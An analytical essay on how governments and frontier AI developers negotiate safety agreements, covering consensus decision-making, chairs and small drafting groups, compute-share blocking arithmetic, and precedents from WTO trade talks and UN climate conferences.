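# How states and private developers reach agreement on frontier AI safety in international forums

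## How international forums reach agreement without a vote

Since 2023, governments and technology companies have agreed to a series of declarations, codes and pledges on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few private companies, most of them in the United States, train these models. The texts have come out of summits, United Nations meetings, bilateral talks and arrangements among the companies. Participants have rarely voted on them. Instead, they have adopted a text when nobody formally objected, or the organisers have opened it for signature. In both cases, much of the bargaining takes place before the meeting that announces the result.

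"Safety" has a fairly narrow meaning in these talks. It covers severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and loss of control, where a system acts in ways that the people responsible for it cannot correct or stop. It also covers two remedies, testing models and reporting serious incidents. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025/26 applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues add a third kind of harm, systemic risk to societies and economies. They surveyed and interviewed experts and concluded that incident reporting is among the easier places to start, since it does not require anyone to share sensitive technical details or access to computing power.

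### Consensus, unanimity, voting and open signature

Consensus is the adoption of a text without a vote because no participant formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, sets out this rule in a footnote to its founding agreement. According to South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), a WTO body's decision counts as taken by consensus unless a member present at the meeting formally objects. Members do not have to support the decision, so a member that criticises it but raises no formal objection has consented. An absent member cannot block it. Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki point out in *Silence in WTO* that silence can therefore be a deliberate position.

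Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every participant has to say yes. In a vote, a majority of a set size decides, and the minority usually has to accept the result. With open signature, drafters publish a text and each state or company decides for itself whether to sign, so there is no collective decision. A reluctant government can block a consensus text but can only decline to sign an open one. Drafters working under consensus therefore tend to weaken the wording until the most reluctant participant can tolerate it. Drafters of an open text can keep strong wording and accept fewer signatories, but this is not worthwhile if the missing signatories are the states or companies that train the models.

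In February 2025, a few WTO members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rulebook, according to Van den Bossche in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. The agreement was plurilateral, meaning it would have bound only the members that joined it. The objectors could still stop it because the WTO's founding agreement allows such additions only by consensus, which a single objection can prevent. Members can still vote on many other decisions. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that the consensus practice generally works well but favours the status quo, and that it does not make members equal, since some can sustain a veto far more easily than others.

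### From first soundings to adoption

Pre-negotiation is the informal work before formal talks that settles who takes part, what is on the agenda and which draft the participants discuss. For example, a government hosting a summit might want a declaration in which states promise to tell each other about serious incidents involving frontier models. Months ahead, its diplomats would ask a few other governments and two or three companies whether they would come, what they would refuse to discuss and whether they could accept the word "incident".

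Harold Saunders developed the idea from his experience of Arab-Israeli diplomacy. In *Pre-Negotiation Phase* (1984), he placed negotiation fourth, after defining the problem, committing to negotiate and arranging the talks, and warned that these earlier phases may take more time and effort than negotiation. For example, Egypt, Israel and the United States had defined the problem at Camp David in 1978 as that of the Palestinian people. Six years later, the Israeli government and others did not accept that definition, and Saunders considered this disagreement a major barrier to talks. The host of the AI summit faces a milder form of the same difficulty. Companies have to take part if the problem is accidents inside them, but if it is the sale of poorly tested models to countries that cannot test them, the buyers have at least as good a claim to take part.

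William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation, marks out the phase more exactly in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2008), which reprints his essay on the subject. It begins when at least one party considers negotiating and tells the others so, and it ends when they agree to formal talks or when one of them drops the idea. He lists seven things that parties do in between:

- find out how risky a deal would be;
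- estimate the cost of agreement and of failure;
- test whether the other side would repay a concession;
- build support at home;
- discard definitions and solutions that lead nowhere;
- choose the participants;
- begin to build trust, sometimes with a temporary halt such as a ceasefire or a moratorium.

On this account, negotiators mostly rule out options during pre-negotiation, then choose among the rest in formal negotiation. A delegation that first sees the draft at the summit may find that its preferred option has already been ruled out.

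Zartman describes a core group that agrees first and then adds only as many other parties as a stable agreement needs. If the main contender or the main issue is left out, he writes, the result may be "an agreement but not a solution". For incident reporting, the main contender could well be a company, which fits awkwardly into a theory built around states.

Scholars disagree about whether these soundings count as negotiating. Janice Gross Stein treats pre-negotiation as a separate process that structures the later talks, according to the summary in *Negotiating in the Balkans*. Zartman regards it as part of the negotiation. The distinction affects who has grounds for complaint. If Zartman is right, a state that was absent from the soundings has missed part of the negotiation, even if the summit itself is open.

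The host now writes a first draft and circulates it. This gives the host an advantage, because its wording stays in the text until someone successfully argues for removing it. Delegations propose changes, and the drafters put square brackets around words still in dispute. One sentence of the declaration might read: "States [shall] [should] notify [the host] [all participants] of serious incidents within [3] [15] days." Words outside the brackets count as provisionally settled, but usually nothing is final until the whole text is.

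Between rounds, like-minded delegations may meet separately as a caucus to agree on a common position. A common position does not by itself give the other side a reason to listen. At the 1992 UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro, developing countries tried to hold together as the Group of 77 and insisted on UN procedures that let them comment on the secretariat's proposals. Most of the weaker parties in the cases Zartman reviews obtained results that were not to their disadvantage, but he names the developing countries at Rio as the exception. He attributes this to rich countries no longer caring enough about the relationship once the Cold War was over.

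The last bracketed passages are often the hardest to settle, and they tend to go to a small group of the delegations with the strongest objections and a few that can speak for others. At the WTO, the invitation-only version of this group is called the Green Room. If the group makes progress, or sometimes because it makes none, the chair produces a compromise text without brackets. A chair's text is a draft that the chair or host writes and everyone else then comments on. Delegations are now asked whether they can accept the whole text, rather than what they want in it.

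To close negotiations, the host may use a silence procedure, sending out the text with a deadline and treating it as accepted unless someone objects by then. The South Centre, a research body of developing countries, classes silence procedures at the WTO as procedural mechanics that rules of procedure may introduce but that cannot alter the consensus standard. Governments keep the right to object, but it becomes harder to use because they have to read the text, consult their ministries and break the silence in their own name before the deadline, which a ministry with two people working on the issue will manage less often than one with forty.

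A participant that is still unhappy with a text at adoption has options other than a veto. When it joins a treaty, it may be able to make a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. With a political declaration, it can read out its own interpretation or dissociate itself from a paragraph. If the text is open for signature, it can decline to sign.

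### Who leads, and what a chair can do

Each of these steps happens only if someone pushes for it. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Oran Young distinguished three types of leadership in such bargaining: structural (through resources), entrepreneurial (through brokering) and intellectual (through ideas).

A structural leader has something that others need or fear to lose. Egypt sought this kind of leader when it worked to bring the United States into its talks with Israel. According to Zartman, it wanted a mediator that was close to Israel and could deliver Israeli agreement. An entrepreneurial leader identifies a possible deal and persuades others to accept it, as Germany did in 1999 while chairing the European Union's talks on Agenda 2000, a package on the budget and farm spending. An intellectual leader supplies the concepts others use to understand the problem. *The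 politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, reports that researchers have taken much interest in the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, which lacked economic weight but exerted influence through scientific expertise and skilled delegations. The review finds that the United States was more often an obstacle, so resources can evidently be used to block agreement as well as to lead.

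Real cases mix the types, as Young expected. The skilled Norwegian delegation, for example, both brokers and advises. Young thought that much of the work happens as different leaders interact, and he took those leaders to be individuals rather than states. In AI, leadership could be divided more sharply than in his cases, with different kinds of organisation holding the computing power, the technical ideas and the diplomatic skill.

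His types describe informal influence, whereas Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, asked what the office of chair adds. He starts from three ways talks fail when nobody runs them. First, agendas become overcrowded or unstable, so states let the chair set the order of business, the format of meetings and the method of drafting. Second, a group needs a single voice when dealing with outsiders, so the chair represents it. Third, the parties can miss a possible deal because each has reason to hide what it would accept.

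Suppose, for example, that governments are negotiating the reporting deadline in the incident declaration. One would accept any deadline of 5 days or more but claims to need 15. Another would accept anything up to 10 days but demands 3. Any deadline between 5 and 10 days would suit both, but their public positions don't overlap. If each tells the chair its true limit in private, the chair can put 7 days into a single negotiating text, and neither has to concede first. Tallberg calls this brokerage. It depends on private meetings in which states disclose their limits, and on the chair's authority to replace rival proposals with one draft.

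The chair in this example could also have proposed 10 days. Both governments would still have accepted, and nobody else would have known that 5 was possible. A chair whose own companies preferred slow reporting would have had a reason to do this. Tallberg expects such behavior because he assumes that chairs are opportunistic and use their information and control of procedure for private gain as well as for the group. His article is purely theoretical, and the tests in his related book come mainly from the European Union, where the same states meet year after year and can retaliate against a chair that does this. States at a one-off summit have less chance to retaliate. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs in multilateral negotiations, agree that a chair can matter a great deal, but only where it has political backing and where its mandate and the decision rules give it enough freedom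 to act.

### Efficiency against legitimacy

Almost everyone accepts that small, informal groups shape these texts. They disagree about whether this is a drawback that must be accepted to reach any agreement, or a way for the powerful to write the rules.

One argument for small groups is that they have fewer possible trades to explore. Among *n* delegations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 190 for a group of 20 and 13,695 for the full membership of the WTO, too many for any plenary to explore. The case also rests on candour, since Zartman argues that parties can state their real interests more freely in pre-negotiation, when they have committed to nothing and can leave easily. On this view, delegations outside the group lose little, because under consensus they can still object at the end.

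Critics doubt that last step most, because a state that objects late must do so alone when a hundred others, perhaps including its main lender or trading partner, are ready to adopt the text. The point about unequal vetoes in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* seriously weakens the efficiency argument here. Tallberg explains the role of chairs by the needs of all parties, but his account also supports the critics, because the privacy that lets a chair find the zone of agreement also hides which terms within that zone the chair favored.

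Defenders can answer that weak parties often do better than their resources suggest, and Zartman's cases partly support this. But many of those cases are talks between two parties, such as Canada and the United States or Andorra and the European Community, so the weaker side was necessarily included. They offer little evidence about how weak parties fare when a drafting group doesn't invite them. The e-commerce episode, by contrast, shows that a few determined governments can hold up a much larger number.

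The experts whom Ebner and colleagues consulted ranked companies lowest of all actors on the qualities they looked for in AI governance, mainly because of profit motives and a lack of transparency. They also recognised that companies hold the expertise and control how models develop. They trusted academics and civil society most but thought that both lacked the power to shape outcomes effectively. These are perceptions, but they suggest that the small group best able to write a workable text on testing may be the one whose text outsiders are least inclined to accept.

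Adoption by consensus doesn't show whether the efficiency view or the critics' view is right, because a state may stay silent out of agreement or resignation, or because its ministry is understaffed. Drafts would provide better evidence. The efficiency view is stronger if texts change in substance after they leave the small group, if the states and companies outside it later carry them out about as faithfully as those inside, and if comparable talks without such a group tend to collapse. The critics' view is stronger if the small group's wording survives almost unchanged, outsiders' proposals go unanswered, and outsiders then decline to sign or quietly ignore what they signed. Comparisons will be rough, since organisers probably turn to small groups most often when the talks are already going badly.

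## Who holds the computing power and whose consent an agreement needs

When a forum decides by consensus, any participating state can block a text on frontier AI. A state or company may also have a separate power, whether or not it attends, to make the text useless after others have adopted it. For example, if a declaration on incident reporting leaves out the developers whose models are most likely to cause serious incidents, the signatories will have little to report to one another.

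The usual measure of this second power is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies because frontier training needs large, expensive and visible data centres. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59.

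### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

The United States is far ahead in the number and power of chips on its territory. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on an October 2026 analysis of customs records, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, and some 18% elsewhere. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, played only marginal roles in AI. They also warned that a machine's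 location does not show who uses it, since many customers rent computing power remotely.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

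The companies that train the best-known models often own few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers, all American or with American parent companies, were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, and one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column gives each developer's share of their combined total.

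| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest runs recommendation feeds, smaller models and other services that have little to do with frontier safety.

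### Why a few large actors may be enough

Concentration of computing power can make cooperation easier. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to supply things that benefit every member, because each member hopes the others will supply them. He made an exception for groups he called "privileged", where at least one member gains so much that it would supply the benefit even if no one else contributed.

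Suppose a reliable test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is worth 100 to all states together and costs 10 to develop. A state whose own benefit is 15 gains 5 by developing the test alone, and everyone else uses it for free. If the test costs 30, no such state will develop it alone, but three of them could pay 10 each and gain 5 apiece, even if nobody else contributed.

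Duncan Snidal made the case for such small groups in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), arguing against the view that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. In the example, if one of the three states leaves, the other two would pay 30 for a combined benefit of 30 and have no reason to continue. So none of the three can count on benefiting without contributing, but each can threaten to leave unless the others offer it better terms.

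Olson's condition depends on a member's share of the benefit, so compute figures alone don't show whether a state meets it. A large share of compute often means a large share of the burden. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, the United States would give up the most, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. Holding 72% of the compute doesn't by itself give it a reason to limit its own training runs. A state with hardly any compute, however, might find it worthwhile to pay for a good test.

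A test remains useful to the states that adopt it even if others stay out, but a limit on training may be worth very little if one large developer ignores it. With limits, an actor large enough to supply a common good can therefore also block one.

### The arithmetic of blocking

Let *s*ᵢ be the share of compute that actor *i* holds, and *q* the share that an agreement must cover. The text may set *q* as a condition for taking effect, as the 1987 ozone treaty did at two-thirds of world consumption, or *q* may simply be the coverage below which the agreement fails in its purpose. Without actor *i*, the others can cover at most 1 − *s*ᵢ. So *i* can block the agreement alone when

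1 − *s*ᵢ < *q*.

Suppose two states hold 75% and 15% of the computing power. If *q* is two-thirds, the first state's participation is enough, and the second cannot block an agreement because the others hold 85%. If *q* is 0.9, either state can block an agreement, and the two together hold exactly the 90% needed to reach one without anyone else.

Epoch now estimates that the United States holds 72% of the world's compute and China about 10%, which changes the second result. The United States can still meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and it can still block an agreement that requires 90%. Without China, an agreement could reach 90% only if every other state joined. The United States and China together hold 82%, so a deal between them would also need states holding another 8%.

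The estimates are too uncertain to show whether China has a veto at a threshold of 0.9. Chinese companies have a recorded 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, or about 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million more were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including the smuggled chips raises the Chinese share to between 6% and 13%, with a middle value of about 8%. China has a veto only if its share is above 10%, in the upper part of that range.

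If an agreement needs the consent of chip owners who hold two-thirds of the computing power, no company can block it alone, because the owners other than Google, the largest, hold 75%. If the threshold is 90%, Google can block it, and Meta, with roughly 10%, is borderline. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 36%, so at least one of them must hold about 12% or more and can also block it.

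An agreement on how companies train frontier models might count only frontier developers' compute. Among the five developers in the table, which leaves out Chinese developers, none can block an agreement alone at a two-thirds threshold. Eight of the ten possible pairs can, all except SpaceXAI with either Anthropic or Meta. At a 90% threshold, each of the five has a veto, but SpaceXAI's margin is only a few hundredths of a percentage point, too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty intervals.

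OpenAI's share is 28% on this count but only 10 to 15% of all operating AI compute. What to count can therefore matter as much as the threshold, so a participant that wants a veto has reason to bargain over both. The number of developers an agreement needs also depends on its subject. Incident reporting could be useful with half of them, whereas a ceiling on training runs probably needs nearly all.

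### Why a company and its home state may both have to agree

The formula treats each actor as a single party that can deliver its share. This is often wrong for frontier AI, because a company controls the models while its home state has legal authority over the company.

Suppose the home state signs the incident declaration and promises to notify other governments within seven days. Its officials will usually learn of an accident inside a company only if the company tells them. The state can pass a law requiring the company to report accidents, and then it no longer strictly needs the company's consent. But it still depends on the company's engineers to recognise the incident and describe it accurately, and the company can lobby against the law or challenge it in court.

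Suppose the company signs but its home state doesn't. The company can promise to report incidents to a foreign testing institute, but its government may classify the details or forbid their export. If several companies agree to hold back a type of model, competition authorities may treat the arrangement as a cartel.

If an agreement needs consent from both developers and their home states, *q* should count only the compute of developers for which both have consented. A state's refusal can therefore remove far more compute than a single company's. If Anthropic alone refuses, the other four developers in the table still cover 81% of the group's compute, but if the United States refuses, coverage could fall to zero even with all five companies willing. A state's absence matters less for a purely voluntary pledge, because its government may not object to its companies joining.

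A developer's home state is sometimes hard to identify. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but has an American parent company. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of companies headquartered in a country from activities on its territory, and notes that neither connection alone establishes government control. The chips' owner may also matter, because a cloud company could report unusually large training runs or cut off a customer that broke an agreement. Google would then be policing Anthropic, which is both its customer and its competitor.

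### What states with little compute can bring

By the blocking formula, most governments count for almost nothing. They have other things that developers and major powers need.

Customers are one source of leverage over developers. OpenAI serves around one billion users, nearly three times the population of the United States, so most of them must live elsewhere. A large market such as the European Union can set safety conditions for companies that sell there, even if it doesn't own the chips that run the models.

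Chip-making gives a few places a stronger hold. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines needed to make them. But places that refused to supply these products would also hurt themselves. Taiwan would damage its most important industry and anger the state it relies on for protection. A market regulator's threat is easier to believe because the regulator can ask for something small, such as a test report.

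Land and electricity matter more as data centres grow. Belfield cites a projection that a single frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear plants. Malaysia already hosts much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch tracks overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that about 94% of the capacity at those sites is in three locations in Johor. A government that issues permits and allocates power for such sites could ask what runs there.

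Governments can also offer testing expertise and data, such as health records or text in languages that developers cover poorly. When Belfield wrote in 2024, the international network of AI safety institutes included Singapore, Canada, South Korea and Australia, none of which was a major holder of compute. Their approval can also make an agreement more credible. Ebner and colleagues found low trust in companies, so many outsiders would probably see a safety standard backed only by the United States and its developers as companies certifying their own products.

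Some governments may not know which positions their countries occupy in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov compared those positions with 117 policy documents and found that governments tended to write about language models and investment, and to overlook materials, packaging and networking equipment. Vietnam, for instance, hosts four recorded positions, including chip assembly and testing, but its own firms are linked to only one.

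### How well compute share measures the power to block

The formula uses shares of computing power, but a developer's capabilities depend on the absolute amount it has. An agreement that covered 90% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would leave out about 2 million, more than OpenAI was using at the time. An organisation that gathered most of those could become a frontier developer without breaching the threshold.

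Better methods make this gap more serious, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) than xAI's Grok 4. It gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to pruning and more careful selection of data. The smaller model did not necessarily take 90 times less compute to train, and it may not match Grok 4 on other benchmarks. Still, Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements, or training spread over many sites, would make his compute-based institutions much less attractive. The parties to an agreement could lower the amount of compute at which its rules apply, but the agreement would then have to cover many more companies.

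Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken the measure in another way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that developers cannot recall these models once released and that users can strip out their safeguards by further training. If developers with 95% of frontier compute agree not to release models that give serious help with biological weapons, one developer in the remaining 5% can undo much of the agreement by publishing a single capable model. For this kind of rule *q* is close to 1, and even a small developer near the frontier has something like a veto. Large-scale misuse still requires compute to run the model, but a small group planning one attack may not need much.

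The three ways of counting give different results for rented compute. If a Chinese company leases chips in Johor, the chips are in Malaysia and may belong to a firm from a third country. ChinaTalk estimates that such remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models, some 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. If the 10% of compute that Epoch locates in China makes up the other four-fifths, China's share by use is about 12.5%, enough for a veto at a threshold of 0.9.

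That veto would rest partly on rented chips that the US government can restrict. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. If the US enforces it strictly, China's share of computing power by use could fall below the level needed for a veto, although ChinaTalk doubts that enforcement is assured. Even without the rented chips, Chinese developers would still have the models they have already trained and could still release them.

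The shares also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at year-end was less than a year old. If negotiators wrote one year's shares into a treaty, the list of parties able to block it could be wrong before their parliaments ratified the treaty.

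## Small-group drafting in trade and climate talks

Trade negotiators have long worked with an imbalance like the one in AI. Any WTO member can block a consensus, but a few members control most of the market access that the others want. Jones (2007), in *Regionalism and the Problem of Representation in the WTO*, put trade between the United States or the European Union and their partners at more than half of the world total. The WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), therefore offer decades of evidence on how large economies draft a text and when the others refuse it.

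### Who is in the Green Room

The Green Room is the nickname of the WTO director-general's conference room, and it also refers to invitation-only meetings held there or at ministerial conferences. According to the WTO's introductory guide, 20 to 40 delegations attend, and the director-general or the minister chairing a conference can call the meeting. Jones puts the number at 8 to 35. The host chooses the guests and nobody takes formal minutes. In a later article, *Green room politics and the WTO's crisis of representation* (2009), Jones reports the criticism that invitations tend to favour large and high-income members.

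In trade talks, the largest traders usually agree on a draft before it goes to other members. Under GATT, the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), had to agree first. Canada and Japan, the other members of the "Quad", typically joined next, followed by a wider group and finally the full membership. Richard Blackhurst calls this the concentric-circles model in *Reforming WTO Decision Making*. Since the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, a deal between the United States and the EU has no longer been enough, though Jones still considered it necessary in 2007.

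Each circle makes the text harder to change. Suppose the United States agrees to cut farm subsidies in return for stronger patent rules. If a member of the outermost circle then asks for weaker patent rules, it puts the subsidy cuts at risk, so every country that exports grain has a reason to oppose the request.

The WTO's guide defends small meetings because governments rarely change their positions in front of the whole membership. It adds that chairs report back regularly and that coalition coordinators can speak for members outside the room. Patel (2007), in *New Faces in the Green Room*, found that the use of coordinators had changed who attends. Earlier, only a handful of developing countries took part, each representing only itself. By 2007, Brazil coordinated a group on agriculture called the G-20 (unrelated to the summits of large economies), and South Africa coordinated another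 on industrial goods.

A coordinator has to make concessions in bargaining, and an absent member can't easily get compensation if the coordinator concedes the wrong thing. Jones thinks the European Union can speak for all its members because they have merged their trade policies and can compensate one another. Few other groups can do that. Several scholars proposed replacing the Green Room with a formal committee of 20 to 30 members, but governments had endorsed none of these plans when Patel wrote.

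### Why weaker members rarely block

Members outside the drafting group rarely use their right to object to the finished text, mainly because they have poor alternatives to a deal. If a global deal fails, a large economy can sign preferential agreements with partners of its choice, while a small exporter has to negotiate alone with that large economy. The small exporter will therefore often accept a small share of the gains from a global deal.

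Bundling agreements together adds to the pressure to accept them. Since the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations of 1986 to 1994, trade negotiators have usually worked under a "single undertaking", in which members accept all the agreements or none. A government that rejected the patent rules would have to give up the textile exports as well.

Staffing matters too. According to a WTO history, the Quad members were once almost alone in keeping large missions in Geneva that worked only on GATT. Their advantage has since shrunk, as the total number of diplomats posted there grew more than fivefold between 1982 and 2012.

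A developing-country delegate told Focus on the Global South, in *power politics in the WTO* (2003), that the draft declaration for the Doha ministerial conference of 2001 arrived on a Saturday and that 20 developing countries had asked for changes in writing by Monday. More staff would not have helped them, because Stuart Harbinson, the chair of the WTO's General Council, refused. The delegate is anonymous and the publisher campaigns against the WTO, so this is one side's account. Still, it shows how consensus can protect a draft. Any of the 20 could have blocked the whole declaration at Doha, but to change a paragraph they needed the chair, or everyone else, to agree.

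### How the United States and the European Community closed the Uruguay Round

Richard Steinberg, a law professor, developed the best-known critique of this system in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002). He distinguishes two kinds of bargaining under consensus. In law-based bargaining, states respect one another's formal equality, and the results are roughly balanced and leave no state worse off. In power-based bargaining, states use resources outside the formal rules, above all the size of their markets, which invisibly gives some of them more influence. The results are lopsided and may leave some states worse off, even though all of them consented.

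Steinberg finds that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining. The close matters more because that is when the texts become binding law. He also explains that powerful states keep the consensus rule because it preserves the appearance of equality and lets them learn what others want and will tolerate, which helps them set the agenda. He calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy".

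His main example is the end of the Uruguay Round. The United States and the EC wanted binding rules on services, investment and intellectual property, but many developing countries did not. In *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, Raghavan (1990) reported from Geneva at the time that some of their diplomats privately planned not to sign those agreements. GATT law seemed to allow this. An amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bound only those that accepted it. The parties could not abolish GATT without general agreement, though any one of them could leave.

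Beder's *Uruguay Round Negotiations* quotes Steinberg on how American negotiators used that opening. In the spring of 1990 they began to build support inside their government for what some of them called "the power play". The plan was to put all the agreements into one new organisation, join it, and then withdraw from their old GATT commitments. Countries that did not join would keep a treaty with one another but lose their guaranteed access to the American and European markets. The Americans presented the plan to the EC in October 1990, and Steinberg says the EC agreed to back it.

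Raghavan's report from that month suggests that the EC was more hesitant. Its negotiators thought leaving GATT was unwise at that stage and preferred a single protocol that required countries to accept nearly all of it if they accepted any part. They kept the option of withdrawing as leverage in case too few countries accepted. From 1991 every draft contained the whole package. The WTO agreement of 1994 bound every member to it, and the United States and the EC then left the old GATT.

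To illustrate why this worked with invented numbers, suppose the old GATT is worth 10 to a developing country. The new package adds 3 for market access and subtracts 5 for new obligations, so it is worth 8. If the country can keep the old treaty as it was, it refuses the package. Once the two largest markets have left the old treaty, that treaty is worth only 2, so the country signs the package even though it ends up worse off than before.

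Whether real countries lost in this way depends on the baseline. Some may well have lost compared with a GATT that carried on unchanged. But the United States was already using bilateral trade sanctions to obtain patent reforms, and if it would have relied on them more without a deal, the old GATT was no longer worth 10 to anyone. The deal also included better market access for textiles and farm goods, which developing countries had sought. Jones adds that even the largest traders cannot fully control the talks, because a global agreement brings them benefits that separate deals with selected partners don't.

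But the chair's control of the text helped them. Beder cites an interview in which a senior American trade official described Peter Sutherland, GATT's last director-general, as "conspiring with us". Any change to his drafts required consensus, which the official thought only the United States and possibly the European Union could organise in the time available. Beder is a critic of business influence on government and quotes the remark second-hand, but it fits the pattern at Doha.

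A similar exit in AI would require something the leaders can withhold from those who stay out. Advanced chips or early access to models might work, but a limit on dangerous training runs would not, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they sign. The United States could also leave GATT and raise tariffs on its own authority, whereas access to a frontier model also depends on the company that owns it.

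### Seattle and Cancún, where outsiders refused

In Seattle in late 1999, ministers tried to launch the first trade round under the WTO. The American trade representative chaired the conference, and much of the work took place in Green Room meetings that left out most developing countries. Groups of African, Caribbean and Latin American ministers announced that they would not join a consensus on texts they had not helped write. The conference ended without a declaration.

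Patel and Blackhurst both treat Seattle as a crisis of exclusion. Blackhurst notes that many members had already attacked the concentric circles at the Singapore conference in 1996, and he expected further damage to the WTO whenever a host shut out members that wanted to attend. Charnovitz (2002), in *Triangulating the World Trade Organization*, attributes the failure largely to disagreement over which new issues belonged on the agenda. The major powers were themselves divided over agriculture and had not agreed on a text, so we can't learn from Seattle whether excluded members can defeat a text that those powers have settled.

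The 2003 conference in Cancún comes closer to such a test. A month earlier, the United States and the European Union had proposed a joint text on agriculture, much as they would have done under GATT. Brazil, India, China, South Africa and others responded by forming the G-20 and submitting their own proposal. A larger coalition of mostly poorer countries, the G-90, opposed negotiations on investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures, known as the "Singapore issues". Both coalitions held together through the conference, and the Mexican chair closed the meeting when the members could not agree on the Singapore issues.

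Coalitions are hard to hold together because outsiders can offer individual members side deals. Suppose five countries can each expect to gain 2 if they negotiate separately and 3 if they stay united. If the group needs all five to be taken seriously, a major power can break it by offering one member 4. Jones therefore stresses trust between the partners, and notes that countries with few analysts find it hard even to estimate what a coalition is worth to them. The G-20 had some protection from such offers because it included several large economies and dealt with only one subject.

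At Cancún, a caucus could block a text it disliked, but blocking it did not secure the agreement the caucus wanted. WTO members later dropped three of the four Singapore issues, which was a success for the G-90. But the cuts in rich countries' farm support that the G-20 had sought did not follow, and the WTO suspended the whole round in July 2006. Jones described this risk when he wrote that a coalition threatening to reject consensus puts every member's possible gains at stake, including its own.

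### Copenhagen and Cancún on climate

Governments also negotiate by consensus under the UN climate convention, in this case because they never agreed on a voting rule. They never adopted a definition of consensus like the one in the WTO's footnote either, so in practice the chair has more room to decide whether an objection counts.

In December 2009, some 120 heads of state and government came to Copenhagen to conclude a comprehensive climate agreement. When the official talks stalled, a group of about two dozen leaders drafted a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled its last points among themselves. Several delegations, including those of Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, then objected in the full conference, partly to the content and partly to the way a few leaders had produced it. The conference only "took note" of the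 accord, acknowledging it without adopting it. States could then associate themselves with it one by one, which made it similar to a text open for signature.

A year later, a conference in Cancún adopted decisions that included much of the accord's content. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, chaired it. Her government had consulted widely during the year, including with countries that had objected in Copenhagen. On the last night, only Bolivia opposed the text. Espinosa ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto, noted Bolivia's position and declared the decisions adopted.

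Bolivia's formal objection would have been enough to block the Cancún agreement under the WTO's footnote on consensus. The chair's ruling held because nearly every other delegation supported it and because the agreement did not depend on Bolivia, which produces a tiny share of world emissions. If the chair had overruled the United States or China, the agreement would have lacked the support of one of the largest emitters.

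### How far good management explains the difference

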